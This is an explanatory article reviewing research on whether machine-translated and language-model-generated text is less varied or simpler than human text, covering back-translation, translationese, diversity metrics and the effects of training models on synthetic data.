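# Is model-generated text simpler than human text, and what happens to models trained on it? Evidence from back-translation and language models

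## Back-translation, generated text and how variety in text is measured

Synthetic text is text that a model produces, such as a translation, a rewritten web page or an answer to a prompt. It tends to use a narrower range of words and sentence structures than human text, but developers still train models on it. Translation researchers were early to do so with back-translation, in which a machine translates human sentences to make training data for another translation system.

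Three claims about synthetic text can each be true without the others: that it is simpler than human text, that it is less varied, and that training on it does harm. People who worry about synthetic text often make all three at once, but back-translated sentences can be monotonous and still improve the system trained on them.

The question has become more pressing because language models are now trained on so much synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls such text a standard component of language-model training. It cites Nemotron-CC, a corpus for which developers had a model rephrase two trillion tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens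 for the Trinity family of open models, the largest of which was trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus for pretraining (the long first stage of training), developed from some 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

One reason is that web text is running short. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures the shortage by dividing the amount of web text available by the amount that would make the best use of a given computing budget. This ratio used to be above 1, but the paper estimates that it will be around 0.1 for the next generation of the largest models. Training on the same text again helps little after a few passes.

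Synthetic text also gets into training data unintentionally. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the errors of AI-writing detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, including pages that a person wrote and a model polished, and that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share ranges from 11.6% of pages on the web's most central domains to 27.5% on the least connected.

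### How back-translation works

A translation system learns from parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The textbook example in Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, pairs "The green witch arrived" with "Llegó la bruja verde". One half of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the target sentence token by token, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the source and on the words so far. Training adjusts the network to make the real translation more probable. For a source sentence x and a target sentence y₁, y₂, …, yₘ, it lowers the quantity

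loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The sum is over the words of the target sentence. The system is conditioned on the source sentence but is not scored on its ability to generate it.

Parallel data is scarce, because somebody has to translate it. Text in a single language is plentiful. For their English–German experiments, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million sentence pairs and 160 million German sentences without a translation. Back-translation puts the second kind of text to use. Suppose, as Jurafsky and Martin do, that the aim is a system from Navajo into English, and that few Navajo–English pairs exist:

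1. Train a reverse system, from English into Navajo, on the few real pairs.
2. Collect a large body of English that people wrote, and have the reverse system translate it into Navajo.
3. Pair each synthetic Navajo sentence with the human English sentence it came from.
4. Add these pairs to the real ones and train the final system, from Navajo into English, on the mixture.

*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) notes that older statistical systems had already used the method. Sennrich and colleagues brought it to neural translation. They had a German-to-English system translate 3.6 million German sentences, which took about a week on one graphics processor, and mixed the results with the real pairs without labeling either kind. Translation quality rose by 2.8 to 3.7 points of BLEU, a score explained below, across both directions between English and German.

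They also tried a cruder method, pairing each extra German sentence with a single placeholder word instead of a back-translation, so that the system had to predict each German word from the ones before it alone. This gained 0.4 to 0.5 points for a single English-to-German system. With too many such examples, however, the network unlearned its reliance on the source sentence. Back-translations, even imperfect ones, help prevent this by keeping the source useful for prediction.

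### Text a model reads and text it learns to write

In the Navajo example, the synthetic Navajo is the system's input, and people wrote all the English it learns to produce. If the Navajo is repetitive, the system gets poor practice for the range of sentences that real speakers will give it, and if the Navajo is wrong, the system learns false correspondences. But nothing in the training rewards repetitive English. In the dummy-source experiment, which is the extreme case, the input held no information, yet the system still learned something from the human sentences on the output side.

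Forward translation reverses this arrangement. A machine translates human source sentences, and its translations become the targets, so the new system is trained to reproduce the machine's wording. The same is true of distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, and of pretraining on synthetic documents. A language model has no separate source sentence. It predicts each token from the ones before it, so every token in a synthetic document is first a target and then context for later tokens.

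Back-translation is therefore a weak guide to what happens in language models. Even if a translation system can train on unvaried, regular source sentences without translating worse, that gives little reason to expect the same of a language model that learns to write such sentences.

### Translationese

Human translations also differ from text originally written in the same language. The features that set translated text apart are called "translationese". In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to Gellerstam's work in the 1980s. They describe translated text as typically following the source language in word choice and word order, and using simpler and more explicit constructions than a native writer would choose.

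Nearly every pair in a parallel corpus has translationese on at least one side. Researchers call a pair source-original if the source text was written first and target-original if the target text was. Sometimes both sides are translations from a third language. "Human text" is therefore an ambiguous standard. A machine translation may look about as varied as a professional's translation of the same article, while both are less varied than an article originally written in that language.

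Riley and colleagues tested how far human and machine translationese resemble each other. They trained classifiers to separate original sentences from machine translations, then tried them on human translations. The classifiers reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.81 for French and 0.85 for German, but subject matter may have helped, since French and American newspapers cover different things. To remove that clue, the researchers trained new classifiers on sentences that a machine had translated out of the language and back again, which keeps the content fixed. The scores fell to 0.68 and 0.65. A classifier can score 0.67 on an evenly split test set by putting every sentence in one class, so the evidence for a shared style is thin once topic is controlled for.

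### Measuring words

The oldest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio. Tokens here are running words and types are different words, so for a text of n words with V different ones,

TTR = V / n

Unigram entropy also takes account of how evenly the writer uses those words. If word i makes up a share pᵢ of the text, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Entropy is highest when every word is equally common.

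Two invented passages of sixteen words each illustrate the difference. The plain one is: "The dog ran home. The cat ran home. The dog sat down. The cat sat down." It has seven types, or distinct words. "The" occurs four times, a quarter of the text, and contributes ¼ × 2 = 0.5 bits of entropy. The other six words occur twice each and contribute ⅛ × 3 = 0.375 bits each. The varied passage is: "A terrier bolted home while the cat, unimpressed, dozed on the warm bricks beside our gate." Its only repeated word is "the", which occurs twice.

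| Text | Words | Types | Type-token ratio | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain passage | 16 | 7 | 0.44 | 2.75 |
| Varied passage | 16 | 15 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| Varied passage, printed twice | 32 | 15 | 0.47 | 3.88 |

The last row shows the trouble with the ratio. Printing the varied passage twice leaves the mix of words exactly as it was, and the ratio halves, almost to the level of the plain passage. Nobody prints an essay twice, but ordinary writing has a milder form of the same problem, because common words keep coming back and new ones arrive ever more slowly. Heaps' law describes the slowdown:

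V(n) = K n^β

K and β are constants fitted to the text, with β between 0 and 1. Dividing by n gives TTR = K n^(β−1), which falls as the text grows. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, measured β in six collections of more than a billion words each and found values from 0.53 to 0.61. At those values, a text ten times as long has a type-token ratio only 34% to 41% as high, even if the writer's habits don't change. This measure can't meaningfully compare a short human sample with a long generated one unless both are first cut to the same length.

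Entropy also depends on text length, though less steeply; in very large texts it grows roughly with half the logarithm of the vocabulary. Unlike the type-token ratio, it also depends on how evenly the words are used. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues give the example of a ten-word text in a language with only two words. The type-token ratio is 1/5 whether each word appears five times or one appears nine times and the other once, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 0.47 bits in the second.

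Language matters as much as length. In samples of 1.8 billion words from Twitter, the same authors found a type-token ratio of 0.0016 for English and 0.0074 for Turkish, which builds many word forms by adding endings. A German article and its English translation will therefore differ on these measures even if people wrote both. Tweets also scored higher than books and news, partly because of slang and abbreviations, so a high score doesn't mean the writing is good.

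### Measuring structure, repetition and predictability

To measure sentence structure, researchers first run a parser, a program that draws each sentence as a tree. In one common kind of tree, the main verb is the root and every other word is attached below the word it depends on. A word's depth is the number of steps to it from the root, and a sentence's depth is the depth of its deepest word. "The dog slept" has depth 2, from "slept" to "dog" to "the". "The dog that chased the cat that ate the fish slept" has depth 6, because the second relative clause is attached to a noun inside the first.

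Parse-tree depth measures how elaborate a sentence is, but measuring syntactic diversity requires comparing trees with one another. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* with parse-tree entropy, which applies entropy to sentence structures instead of words, and tree edit distance, which counts the changes that turn one tree into another.

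Other measures look for overlap between outputs. *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts through rewritten articles, uses several:

- Self-BLEU scores each output against all the others by their shared word sequences and takes the average. High values mean that the outputs resemble one another.
- Self-repetition is the proportion of four-word sequences that recur in the corpus.
- The compression ratio compares the size of a corpus before and after a program such as gzip squeezes it, since repetitive text squeezes smaller. Authors divide in either direction, so it pays to check whether high or low means repetitive.
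- Compressing the parts of speech instead of the words shows repeated structure. "The dog ran home" and "A bird flew away" have no word in common but the same sequence of article, noun, verb and adverb.

Length also distorts these measures, so *SPA* drops rewritings under 100 words and cuts the rest to 100. No single measure has become standard. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU together, because the three correlate only weakly.

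Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* uses perplexity to gauge the richness of synthetic sentences, because very regular text is easy to predict. Low perplexity suggests regular text, but high perplexity is weaker evidence of richness, since scrambled text also has high perplexity, as does good text on a subject that was rare in the model's training data.

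BLEU measures something else, namely closeness to a human translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it in 2002. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in a reference translation, and it caps the credit for repeats. Their example is a machine that outputs "the" seven times against the reference "The cat is on the mat." All seven words occur in the reference, but "the" occurs there only twice, so the machine scores 2/7. With p₁ to p₄ as the four shares over a whole test set,

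BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1−r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. Even people score far below 100, and one human translator got 34.7 against four reference translations and 25.7 against two. A good translation loses points whenever its wording differs from the reference, so a system with more varied output can score worse. If the references are themselves translationese, output that resembles translationese can score higher. Riley and colleagues raised their system's score by steering it towards translationese that human raters liked less.

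### Simple text and unvaried text

A single sentence can be simple if it has few words, common ones, and a shallow syntax tree. Variety is a property of a collection of sentences, and it is low when the same choices keep recurring. A third sixteen-word passage has very simple sentences: "Dogs bark. Rain falls. We ate soup. She left early. Birds sing. He paid. Night came." Yet no word recurs, so the type-token ratio is 1 and the entropy is 4 bits, the maximum for sixteen words. The passage scores higher on both measures than the elaborate sentence about the terrier.

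The literature does not always distinguish simplicity from diversity. Riley and colleagues, following earlier work on translationese, treat a low type-token ratio as a sign of simplicity, although the ratio measures how much words are repeated, not how difficult they are. Researchers can often measure both properties from the same raw numbers by summarising them differently. For instance, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level is a readability formula that combines sentence length with syllables per word. Its average over a corpus indicates how simple the text is, while Greenstein and colleagues use its variance as one of their measures of diversity.

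They also give an example of repetition that has nothing to do with simple language. In ToolACE, a synthetic dataset for teaching models to call software functions, US dollars dominate the requests that involve a currency. Each request may be natural on its own, and the narrowness appears only across the whole set. A set of contracts would be repetitive in the same way if their long, heavily subordinated clauses all followed one template.

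## Measurements of machine-translated text

Subject, length and language all affect measures of variety, so a fair comparison of synthetic and human text has to hold them constant. A French-English parallel corpus makes this possible because it pairs each French sentence with a human English version, and a machine can translate the same sentence into a second English version with the same content.

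Burlot and Yvon (2018), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, compared machine-translated English with the English side of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They produced the machine-translated text by running the French and German sides through neural systems. They wanted to train systems that translate out of English, so the English is the source and the French or German is the target. Much of the "human" English is itself a translation, because members of the Parliament speak many languages.

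### How synthetic sources differed from human ones

The synthetic English sentences were shorter on average, and they more often had the same length as their French or German counterparts.

The synthetic sources also followed the word order of the other language more closely than the human sources did. Burlot and Yvon used a program to match each English word with its counterpart in the other language, then computed Kendall's τ. In its simplest form, this is the share of word pairs whose order is reversed between the two sentences. For example, the five words of "I have read the book" make ten pairs, and the German "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" reverses two of them ("read" with "the" and "read" with "book"), which gives 0.2. A value of 0 means that the word order is the same in both sentences. Between English and French, the average was 0.048 for human sources and 0.018 for synthetic ones.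 Between English and German, it was 0.068 for human sources and 0.053 for synthetic ones.

Parse trees were shallower in the synthetic English, slightly when it was translated from French and more noticeably when it was translated from German. A smaller set of words also made up more of the text, new words appeared more slowly as the number of sentences grew, and there were fewer rare words.

Only this last finding is about variety. The others show that the sentences were simpler and the pairs more regular, but they don't show that the text repeated the same few sentence structures.

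### Training on the two kinds of source

Burlot and Yvon then tested what the differences do to a system trained on such text. They started from systems trained on about 4 million sentence pairs from outside the Parliament and continued the training with nearly 2 million Europarl pairs. In most runs the targets were the same human sentences, and only the sources changed. The exception was forward translation, where the starting system itself wrote the targets. These are the BLEU scores on parliamentary text that the systems had not seen:

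| Extra training data | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 21.36 |
| Back-translation by a poor statistical system | 31.55 | 21.84 |
| Back-translation by a strong statistical system | 32.99 | 23.33 |
| Back-translation by a neural system | 33.30 | 23.00 |
| Forward translation | 31.93 | 21.97 |
| Human sources and human targets | 35.10 | 26.74 |

The statistical systems, an older type, assemble translations from phrases counted in parallel text. The poor one was trained on only 50,000 sentence pairs.

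Neural back-translation produced 53% of the gain from human sources for French and 30% for German. The targets were identical, so the remaining 1.8 and 3.7 points must come from the source side. But synthetic sources contain mistakes as well as simpler language, and the mistakes have a large effect. Most of the benefit disappeared when the sources came from a poor statistical system, whose translations into English scored 11 to 12 BLEU points below the neural system's.

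Systems trained on back-translated source text improved quickly and then plateaued, while those trained on human source text were still improving after 400,000 updates. Burlot and Yvon interpret the plateau as overfitting and suggest that the synthetic examples may be too easy.

Another of their experiments fits that reading. They froze the encoder, the part of the network that processes the source sentence, so that the extra data could change only the rest of the network. Freezing it lowered scores by 1.1 BLEU points for French and 1.8 for German when the sources were human, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 when they were neural back-translations. The encoder evidently gained a lot from training on the human English and very little from the synthetic English, whose benefit came mainly through the human sentences on the target side.

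They expected the shorter sentences and similar word order to help, however, and the concentrated vocabulary to hurt. A translation system has to learn which source words bear on each target word, and this is easier when there are few candidates and they come in the expected order. But if a word never appears in the back-translations, they can't train the final system to translate it. They made no prediction about the shallower trees.

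They tested the effect of word order using only human text. From their sentence pairs they drew two training sets of 10 million words, one at random and one made up of pairs with regular word order. The English–French system trained on the regular pairs was better, scoring 33.52 BLEU on parliamentary text against 32.08 for the system trained on random pairs. This may explain why the strong statistical system, whose output is less fluent but stays close to the original word order, was nearly as useful as the neural one for back-translation.

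On news text, however, the gap between 32.16 and 23.05 seems too large for word order alone to explain. Selecting for regular alignment probably also removes pairs whose two halves don't match, and 10 million words contain more training examples if the sentences are short. Regular pairs are clearly good training material, but the experiment can't show that their word order is the reason.

### Systems that translate their own training data

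A system's output may have a narrow vocabulary simply because a new text requires words that were not in its training data. To rule out this explanation, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained systems on about 1.5 million Europarl sentence pairs for each of English–French and English–Spanish, then had them translate the same English sentences. They compared the output with the French and Spanish sentences paired with them in the training data.

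The two texts in this comparison cover the same subject matter, and the system saw a human translation of every sentence during training. If its output is still less varied than the training data, the loss of variety must come from how it learns from the data or how it picks words when translating. This design can't separate the two causes.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues ranked French words by their frequency in the training data to see which ones go missing. They also report the type-token ratio and MTLD, the average number of words before a text's type-token ratio drops below a set value (here 0.72). MTLD depends much less on text length than the type-token ratio does. The recurrent network in the table is an older neural design, and the Transformer is the design behind most current language models.

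| French text | Share of the 1,000 commonest words | Share of words outside the commonest 2,000 | Type-token ratio × 1,000 | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.80% | 13.61% | 3.02 | 119.4 |
| Statistical system | 81.78% | 11.74% | 1.79 | 112.0 |
| Recurrent network | 82.95% | 10.88% | 1.56 | 104.9 |
| Transformer | 82.01% | 11.75% | 2.07 | 115.7 |

All three systems overuse common words, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. For the Transformer, the share of text made up of the 1,000 most common words rose by only 2.2 percentage points, while the type-token ratio fell by 31% and MTLD fell by 3%.

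These figures are consistent if the lost words are mostly rare. In a corpus of tens of millions of words, a large part of the vocabulary occurs only a few times, so losing those words lowers the ratio sharply. A reader would hardly notice the loss because any single page would have contained few of them.

Inflected forms also became rarer. French distinguishes "président" from the feminine "présidente", where English has only "president". The human text had 1,490 instances of "présidente" and the Transformer's had 617, although the masculine singular hardly changed (93,774 and 92,946). Losing a feminine form can do more harm than losing a synonym because it can make the translation wrong.

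Europarl contains both original speeches and translations, which affects the human text used as the standard of comparison. Vanmassenhove and colleagues set this aside because, they argue, it doesn't affect how the algorithms work. But when a speech was originally in French, the system was working from an English translation of it, and a human translator working from the same English would probably also have produced less varied French than the original. Some of the measured loss of variety may therefore come from translation in general.

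An earlier study with the same corpus found a much larger loss. In *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way, 2019), the type-token ratio of the Transformer's French was 63% below that of the human text. The neural systems in that study used a vocabulary of whole words and wrote a placeholder for any word outside it. The 2021 systems, like most neural systems, could build rare words from fragments. Training also differed in other ways, but the whole-word vocabulary probably caused a good part of the loss in the 2019 study.

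The same study gives the example of "picture", which human translators in Europarl translated into Spanish as "imagen", "imágenes", "visión", "foto" and several other words. "Imagen" was the translators' most common choice, and all the systems used it even more often. The rarest options disappeared from the systems' output.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues also looked at back-translation. The human English in their English–Spanish data had 113,692 different words. When a Transformer translated the Spanish side into English, its output had 40,629, and a recurrent network's had 27,349. A statistical system's output had 118,362, more than the human text, probably because such systems copy words they can't translate. (The 2021 study masked these words to avoid inflating the score.)

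They then trained new systems with back-translations as the only sources. The Transformers scored about as well as those trained with human sources, with 36.3 BLEU against 36.0 for French and 39.3 against 39.5 for Spanish. Their French output was also no less varied, with type-token ratios of 2.63 and 2.60 per thousand words on unseen text.

This is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Burlot and Yvon found between back-translated and human sources. The most likely explanation is that the reverse systems in the 2019 study had trained on the same sentences they later translated, while Burlot and Yvon's had never seen parliamentary text and presumably made more mistakes. If so, translation errors account for much of the gap, and the reduced vocabulary matters less than it might seem.

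### Synthetic sources and varied output

Synthetic sources can even make a system's output more varied. In *Combining SMT and NMT Back-Translated Data for Efficient NMT*, Poncelas, Popović and colleagues (2019) started with a German-to-English system trained on a million human-translated sentence pairs and added up to 3 million more English sentences. The German sources for these came from the original parallel data, a statistical system, a neural system or a mixture of the two systems' output. The researchers then counted the different words and part-of-speech sequences in each trained system's English output.

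Every kind of back-translation enlarged the vocabulary of the output more than the human sources did. With 3 million added sentences, the systems trained on synthetic sources also produced more varied syntax than the one trained on human sources. No system's output was as varied as the human reference translation, and the gap was larger in syntax than in vocabulary.

One mixture paired each English sentence with both of its back-translations. With 2 million added sentences, it gave 25.94 BLEU, slightly more than the 25.69 from human sources. With 3 million, it gave slightly less (25.86 against 25.97), probably because the ungrammatical German from the statistical system began to lower translation quality.

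Poncelas and colleagues measured the trained systems' output rather than the source text used in training, so their results are compatible with the finding that back-translated sources are less varied. People had written all the English that these systems learned to produce.

Errors can also increase variety. To check for this, the researchers counted how many four-word sequences in the output also occurred in the reference translation. With a million added sentences, the mixed back-translations led to more matches than human sources did, so at least some of the new variety was useful.

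### Human translators also simplify

In many of these comparisons, the human text is itself a translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite a 2012 study by the linguist Haidee Kruger, who found translated English simpler than comparable untranslated English.

Many professional translators now correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited translations with translations from scratch and raw machine output, using six sets of sentences. In all six, the type-token ratio was highest for translations from scratch, lower for post-edited translations, and lowest for raw machine output.

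The size of the gap varied. In Chinese–English news, machine output scored 7.0% below translation from scratch, and post-edited text 4.8% below. In English–German subtitles, neural output scored 12.2% below, and post-edited text 4.2% below. The Chinese–English set gives the fairer comparison of post-editing with translation from scratch, because professionals did both, while volunteers produced some of the subtitles. However, its raw machine output and the drafts that were post-edited came from different systems.

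Editors evidently restore some of the lost variety, but the machine-translated draft still influences them. Text treated as human translation in a training corpus may therefore have some features of machine translation.

In one analysis by Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt, neural systems from a 2019 news translation competition matched the lexical diversity of human translators. *Thesis proposal* (2024), a survey and research plan on textual diversity, reports this result but argues that news is a poor test, because news translation seldom calls for an inventive vocabulary.

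The same work describes a 2022 study of English–Slovenian translation by Brglez and Vintar. Much of the variety that at first made neural output look more diverse than human translations came from errors and inconsistencies. For example, translating one technical term in three different ways raises a system's diversity score but makes the translation worse.

### Translations by large language models

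Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap between translations by large language models and human translations has narrowed for some models and on some measures, but has not closed. One might expect these models' translations to read more like original writing than those of older translation systems, because the models learn mostly from ordinary text, while the older systems learned mostly from sentence pairs.

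Kong and Macken (2025), in *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News*, found more lexical diversity in translations by language models than in those by dedicated neural systems. Language models specialized for translation produced less diverse vocabulary than general ones. Classifiers could still separate original Chinese almost perfectly from both kinds of machine translation, but they told the two kinds apart only about 70% of the time. One consistent difference is enough for a classifier to identify translations, so near-perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the texts are very different overall. Kong and Macken found that the machine translations had shorter sentences and more frequent conjunctions of contrast, such as "but", among other differences.

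In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), expert translators reviewed translations by language models and found significant translationese errors from every model they examined, in both English–Chinese and German–English.

Machine translations also vary by model. In *GenAIese*, Zou, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 translate 11 academic texts from English into Chinese. GPT-4o's translations had consistently higher type-token ratios, but DeepSeek-V3's received higher quality scores.

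Lexical diversity also varies with the source language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) compares equal amounts of web text machine-translated into English from many languages. Translations from Hungarian and Javanese had relatively high type-token ratios, and those from Kinyarwanda had the lowest. Diversity tended to be higher when the original collection was larger. Limited vocabulary in a translation may therefore come from a narrow set of web pages as much as from the translation model.

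Vocabulary measures can also fail to reflect differences that readers notice. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English passages into Chinese twice, with instructions to be literal and then idiomatic. Annotators rated the degree of translationese from 0 to 5, giving the literal versions an average of 3.38 and the idiomatic ones 1.90. But the type-token ratios were almost the same, at 0.734 for the literal versions and 0.739 for the idiomatic ones. A higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that translationese is disappearing.

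The researchers built a more sensitive measure by training two small language models, one on the literal translations and one on the idiomatic ones. For a translation y of a source text x,

T-index = log P(y | x) under the literal model − log P(y | x) under the idiomatic model

A high value means that the model trained on literal text assigns the translation a higher probability than the other model does. The subject and the author's style should affect both probabilities about equally and so largely cancel out. On 150 translations made without special instructions, the index correlated at 0.42 with human ratings. It was only weakly related to BLEU. Liu and colleagues did not use the index to compare language models with human translators or with older systems, so their results don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

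The broadest evidence on that question concerns how literal translations are. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) used 960 English passages with professional translations into 54 languages and regional varieties. Two dedicated translation models and six language models translated the same passages. The researchers excluded translations with too many errors and scored the rest from 0 (free) to 1 (literal). The score combines six measures, such as how many words have a direct counterpart in the source and how similar the translation's sequence of parts of speech is to the source's.

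Human translations scored 0.582. The larger version of NLLB, a dedicated translation system from 2022, scored 0.615 with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable output. Gemma 4 31B came closest to the human score among the language models, at 0.594, a gap nearly two thirds smaller than NLLB's. Qwen3-8B scored between 0.617 and 0.623, slightly further from the human score than NLLB. All the source text was English. The largest language models tested had about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

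Literalness also depends on how people use a model. When Marmonier and colleagues asked the language models to keep improving their own translations, each new version was generally less literal than the last. By the fifth attempt, the literalness of the Gemma 4 models' translations had fallen to between 0.525 and 0.535, well below that of the human translations.

The models changed 87% to 99% of the human drafts they were given to edit, while human editors changed about half. Human editors were slightly more likely to change literal drafts, whereas the models were slightly more likely to change drafts that were already free and idiomatic. Even so, most of the models made the text less literal more often than they made it more literal.

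## Measurements of text written by language models

People and language models answering an open question can choose different content, unlike translators of the same sentence, and the models often write far more. Content and length both affect measures of variety, so findings about translation may not hold for text that models write themselves.

### Twelve models and human writers on the same questions

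Databricks-Dolly-15K is a dataset of about 15,000 prompts, ranging from factual questions to creative writing, with answers that people wrote. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) also had twelve language models answer the prompts. Four were small (about 8 to 10 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts), four were medium-sized (70 to 123 billion) and four were large, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In each size group, one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models answered all of the roughly 13,500 training prompts, and the other three models each answered a quarter of them.

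| Measure | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 78.5 | 243.2 |
| Lexical diversity (0 to 100) | 89.15 | 79.60 |
| Semantic diversity (0 to 1) | 0.9713 | 0.9507 |
| Vocabulary growth (β in Heaps' law) | 0.618 | 0.531 to 0.576 |
| Median perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B | 7.04 | 1.32 (its own), 2.60 (other small models) |

The models' answers were three times as long, which affects each comparison differently.

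Lexical diversity here is 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU), where Self-BLEU measures overlap between sentences within each answer. A longer answer has more sentences that can overlap, so it tends to score lower even if the writer's habits are the same. The median human answer had only 44 tokens, or two or three sentences. Length therefore probably explains part of the 9.55-point gap, but how much is unknown because Schaffelder and Gatt did not cut the answers to equal length.

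But length doesn't explain the differences among the models. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 308 tokens and scored 82.6, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 248 tokens and scored 75.8. The Llama models had the lowest score in every size group. The overall figure of 79.60 probably gives them extra weight because they answered the most prompts; the unweighted average of the twelve models is 81.5. Larger models were not significantly more diverse than smaller ones.

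To measure semantic diversity, Schaffelder and Gatt converted 5,000 sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings, and averaged the distance between pairs. Answer length should matter less because the units are single sentences. But two random sentences from answers to thousands of different questions are rarely related, whoever wrote them, so nearly any text would score close to 1. The small gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would give similar answers if asked the same question twice.

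Comparisons of vocabulary growth also depend on answer length. According to the fitted curves, the human answers to all 13,500 prompts, about 1.06 million tokens, contain some 66,000 different words, while the same amount of text from Llama-3.1-8B contains about 45,000. But Llama produces that much text in answering less than a third of the prompts, so it has covered far fewer subjects. Its answers to all the prompts contain an estimated 84,000 different words, more than the human answers do.

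Perplexity is also hard to interpret here because it is computed with a Llama model. That model's own answers have the lowest perplexity, followed by those of other models, which may have learned from similar data. Being short also raises an answer's perplexity, because the first words, which are the hardest to predict, make up more of it.

### Fine-tuning on answers from one model or several

Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned (trained further) two Llama models on three sets of the answers: one from a Llama model alone, one from a mixture of four models including Llama, and one from humans. The tuned models answered about 1,500 new prompts from the same dataset. In this table, the synthetic training answers come from models in the same size group as the tuned model, and lower perplexity is better.

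| Training answers | Perplexity on human text, 8B / 70B | Diversity within answers, 8B / 70B | Diversity between answers, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 / 5.94 | 75.12 / 78.11 | 55.11 / 58.39 |
| Llama only | 11.04 / 5.86 | 73.08 / 75.80 | 53.74 / 55.07 |
| Four models | 6.88 / 4.42 | 75.49 / 77.35 | 52.99 / 58.92 |
| Human | 4.34 / 3.68 | 76.55 / 80.56 | 52.08 / 61.46 |

Training on Llama's answers alone reduced the variety within each answer, and the mixture reduced it less or not at all. The mixture also made both models better at predicting human text. When the 70B model trained on answers from small or large models, the mixture again did better than Llama's answers alone, but the differences in variety within answers were not statistically significant.

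The results for diversity between answers are less consistent. The 70B model followed the same pattern, but the 8B model's answers resembled one another most after training on human data. This measure used only 100 answers from each model, so it may be noisy. Fine-tuning did not significantly change semantic diversity.

Schaffelder and Gatt mainly measured how well the original Llama model could predict the tuned models' answers. For the 8B model, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on Llama's answers, 1.38 after training on the mixture and 2.68 after training on human answers. They interpret low perplexity as a sign that a model's output has narrowed. But perplexity also depends on how closely the answers resemble Llama's, and training on other models' answers would reduce that resemblance even if the output became no more varied.

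Another weakness of the design is that the single source was always a Llama model, and Llama's answers were the least diverse in each group. The mixture may have helped because three quarters of it came from models with more varied answers, not because it had several sources. Gemma-2-9B's answers scored 86.5 for lexical diversity, so training on them alone would have helped separate the two explanations. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of source diversity from other differences between the models, such as response style.

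Training data also affected how the models judged other texts. When asked to choose between news summaries, the original 8B model preferred Llama's summaries to other models', with a bias score of 0.258, where 0 means no preference. Training on Llama's answers lowered the score to 0.193, training on the mixture lowered it to 0.159, and training on human answers removed the bias (−0.013).

### Elaborate sentences

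Repetitive answers can still have elaborate sentences. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and speech, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style. They then compared its continuation with the real second passage, which was roughly as long, using 66 features of grammar and style from the work of the linguist Douglas Biber.

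GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. Both features are typical of dense, informational prose. Passives that don't name who acted were about half as common in its text as in people's.

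Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, all had this dense style, even when the passage they continued was informal. The base versions of Llama 3, which had only learned to predict text, used most of the features at close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. Base models, however, tended to repeat themselves. One document from Llama 3 8B contained the name "Deborah" 308 times.

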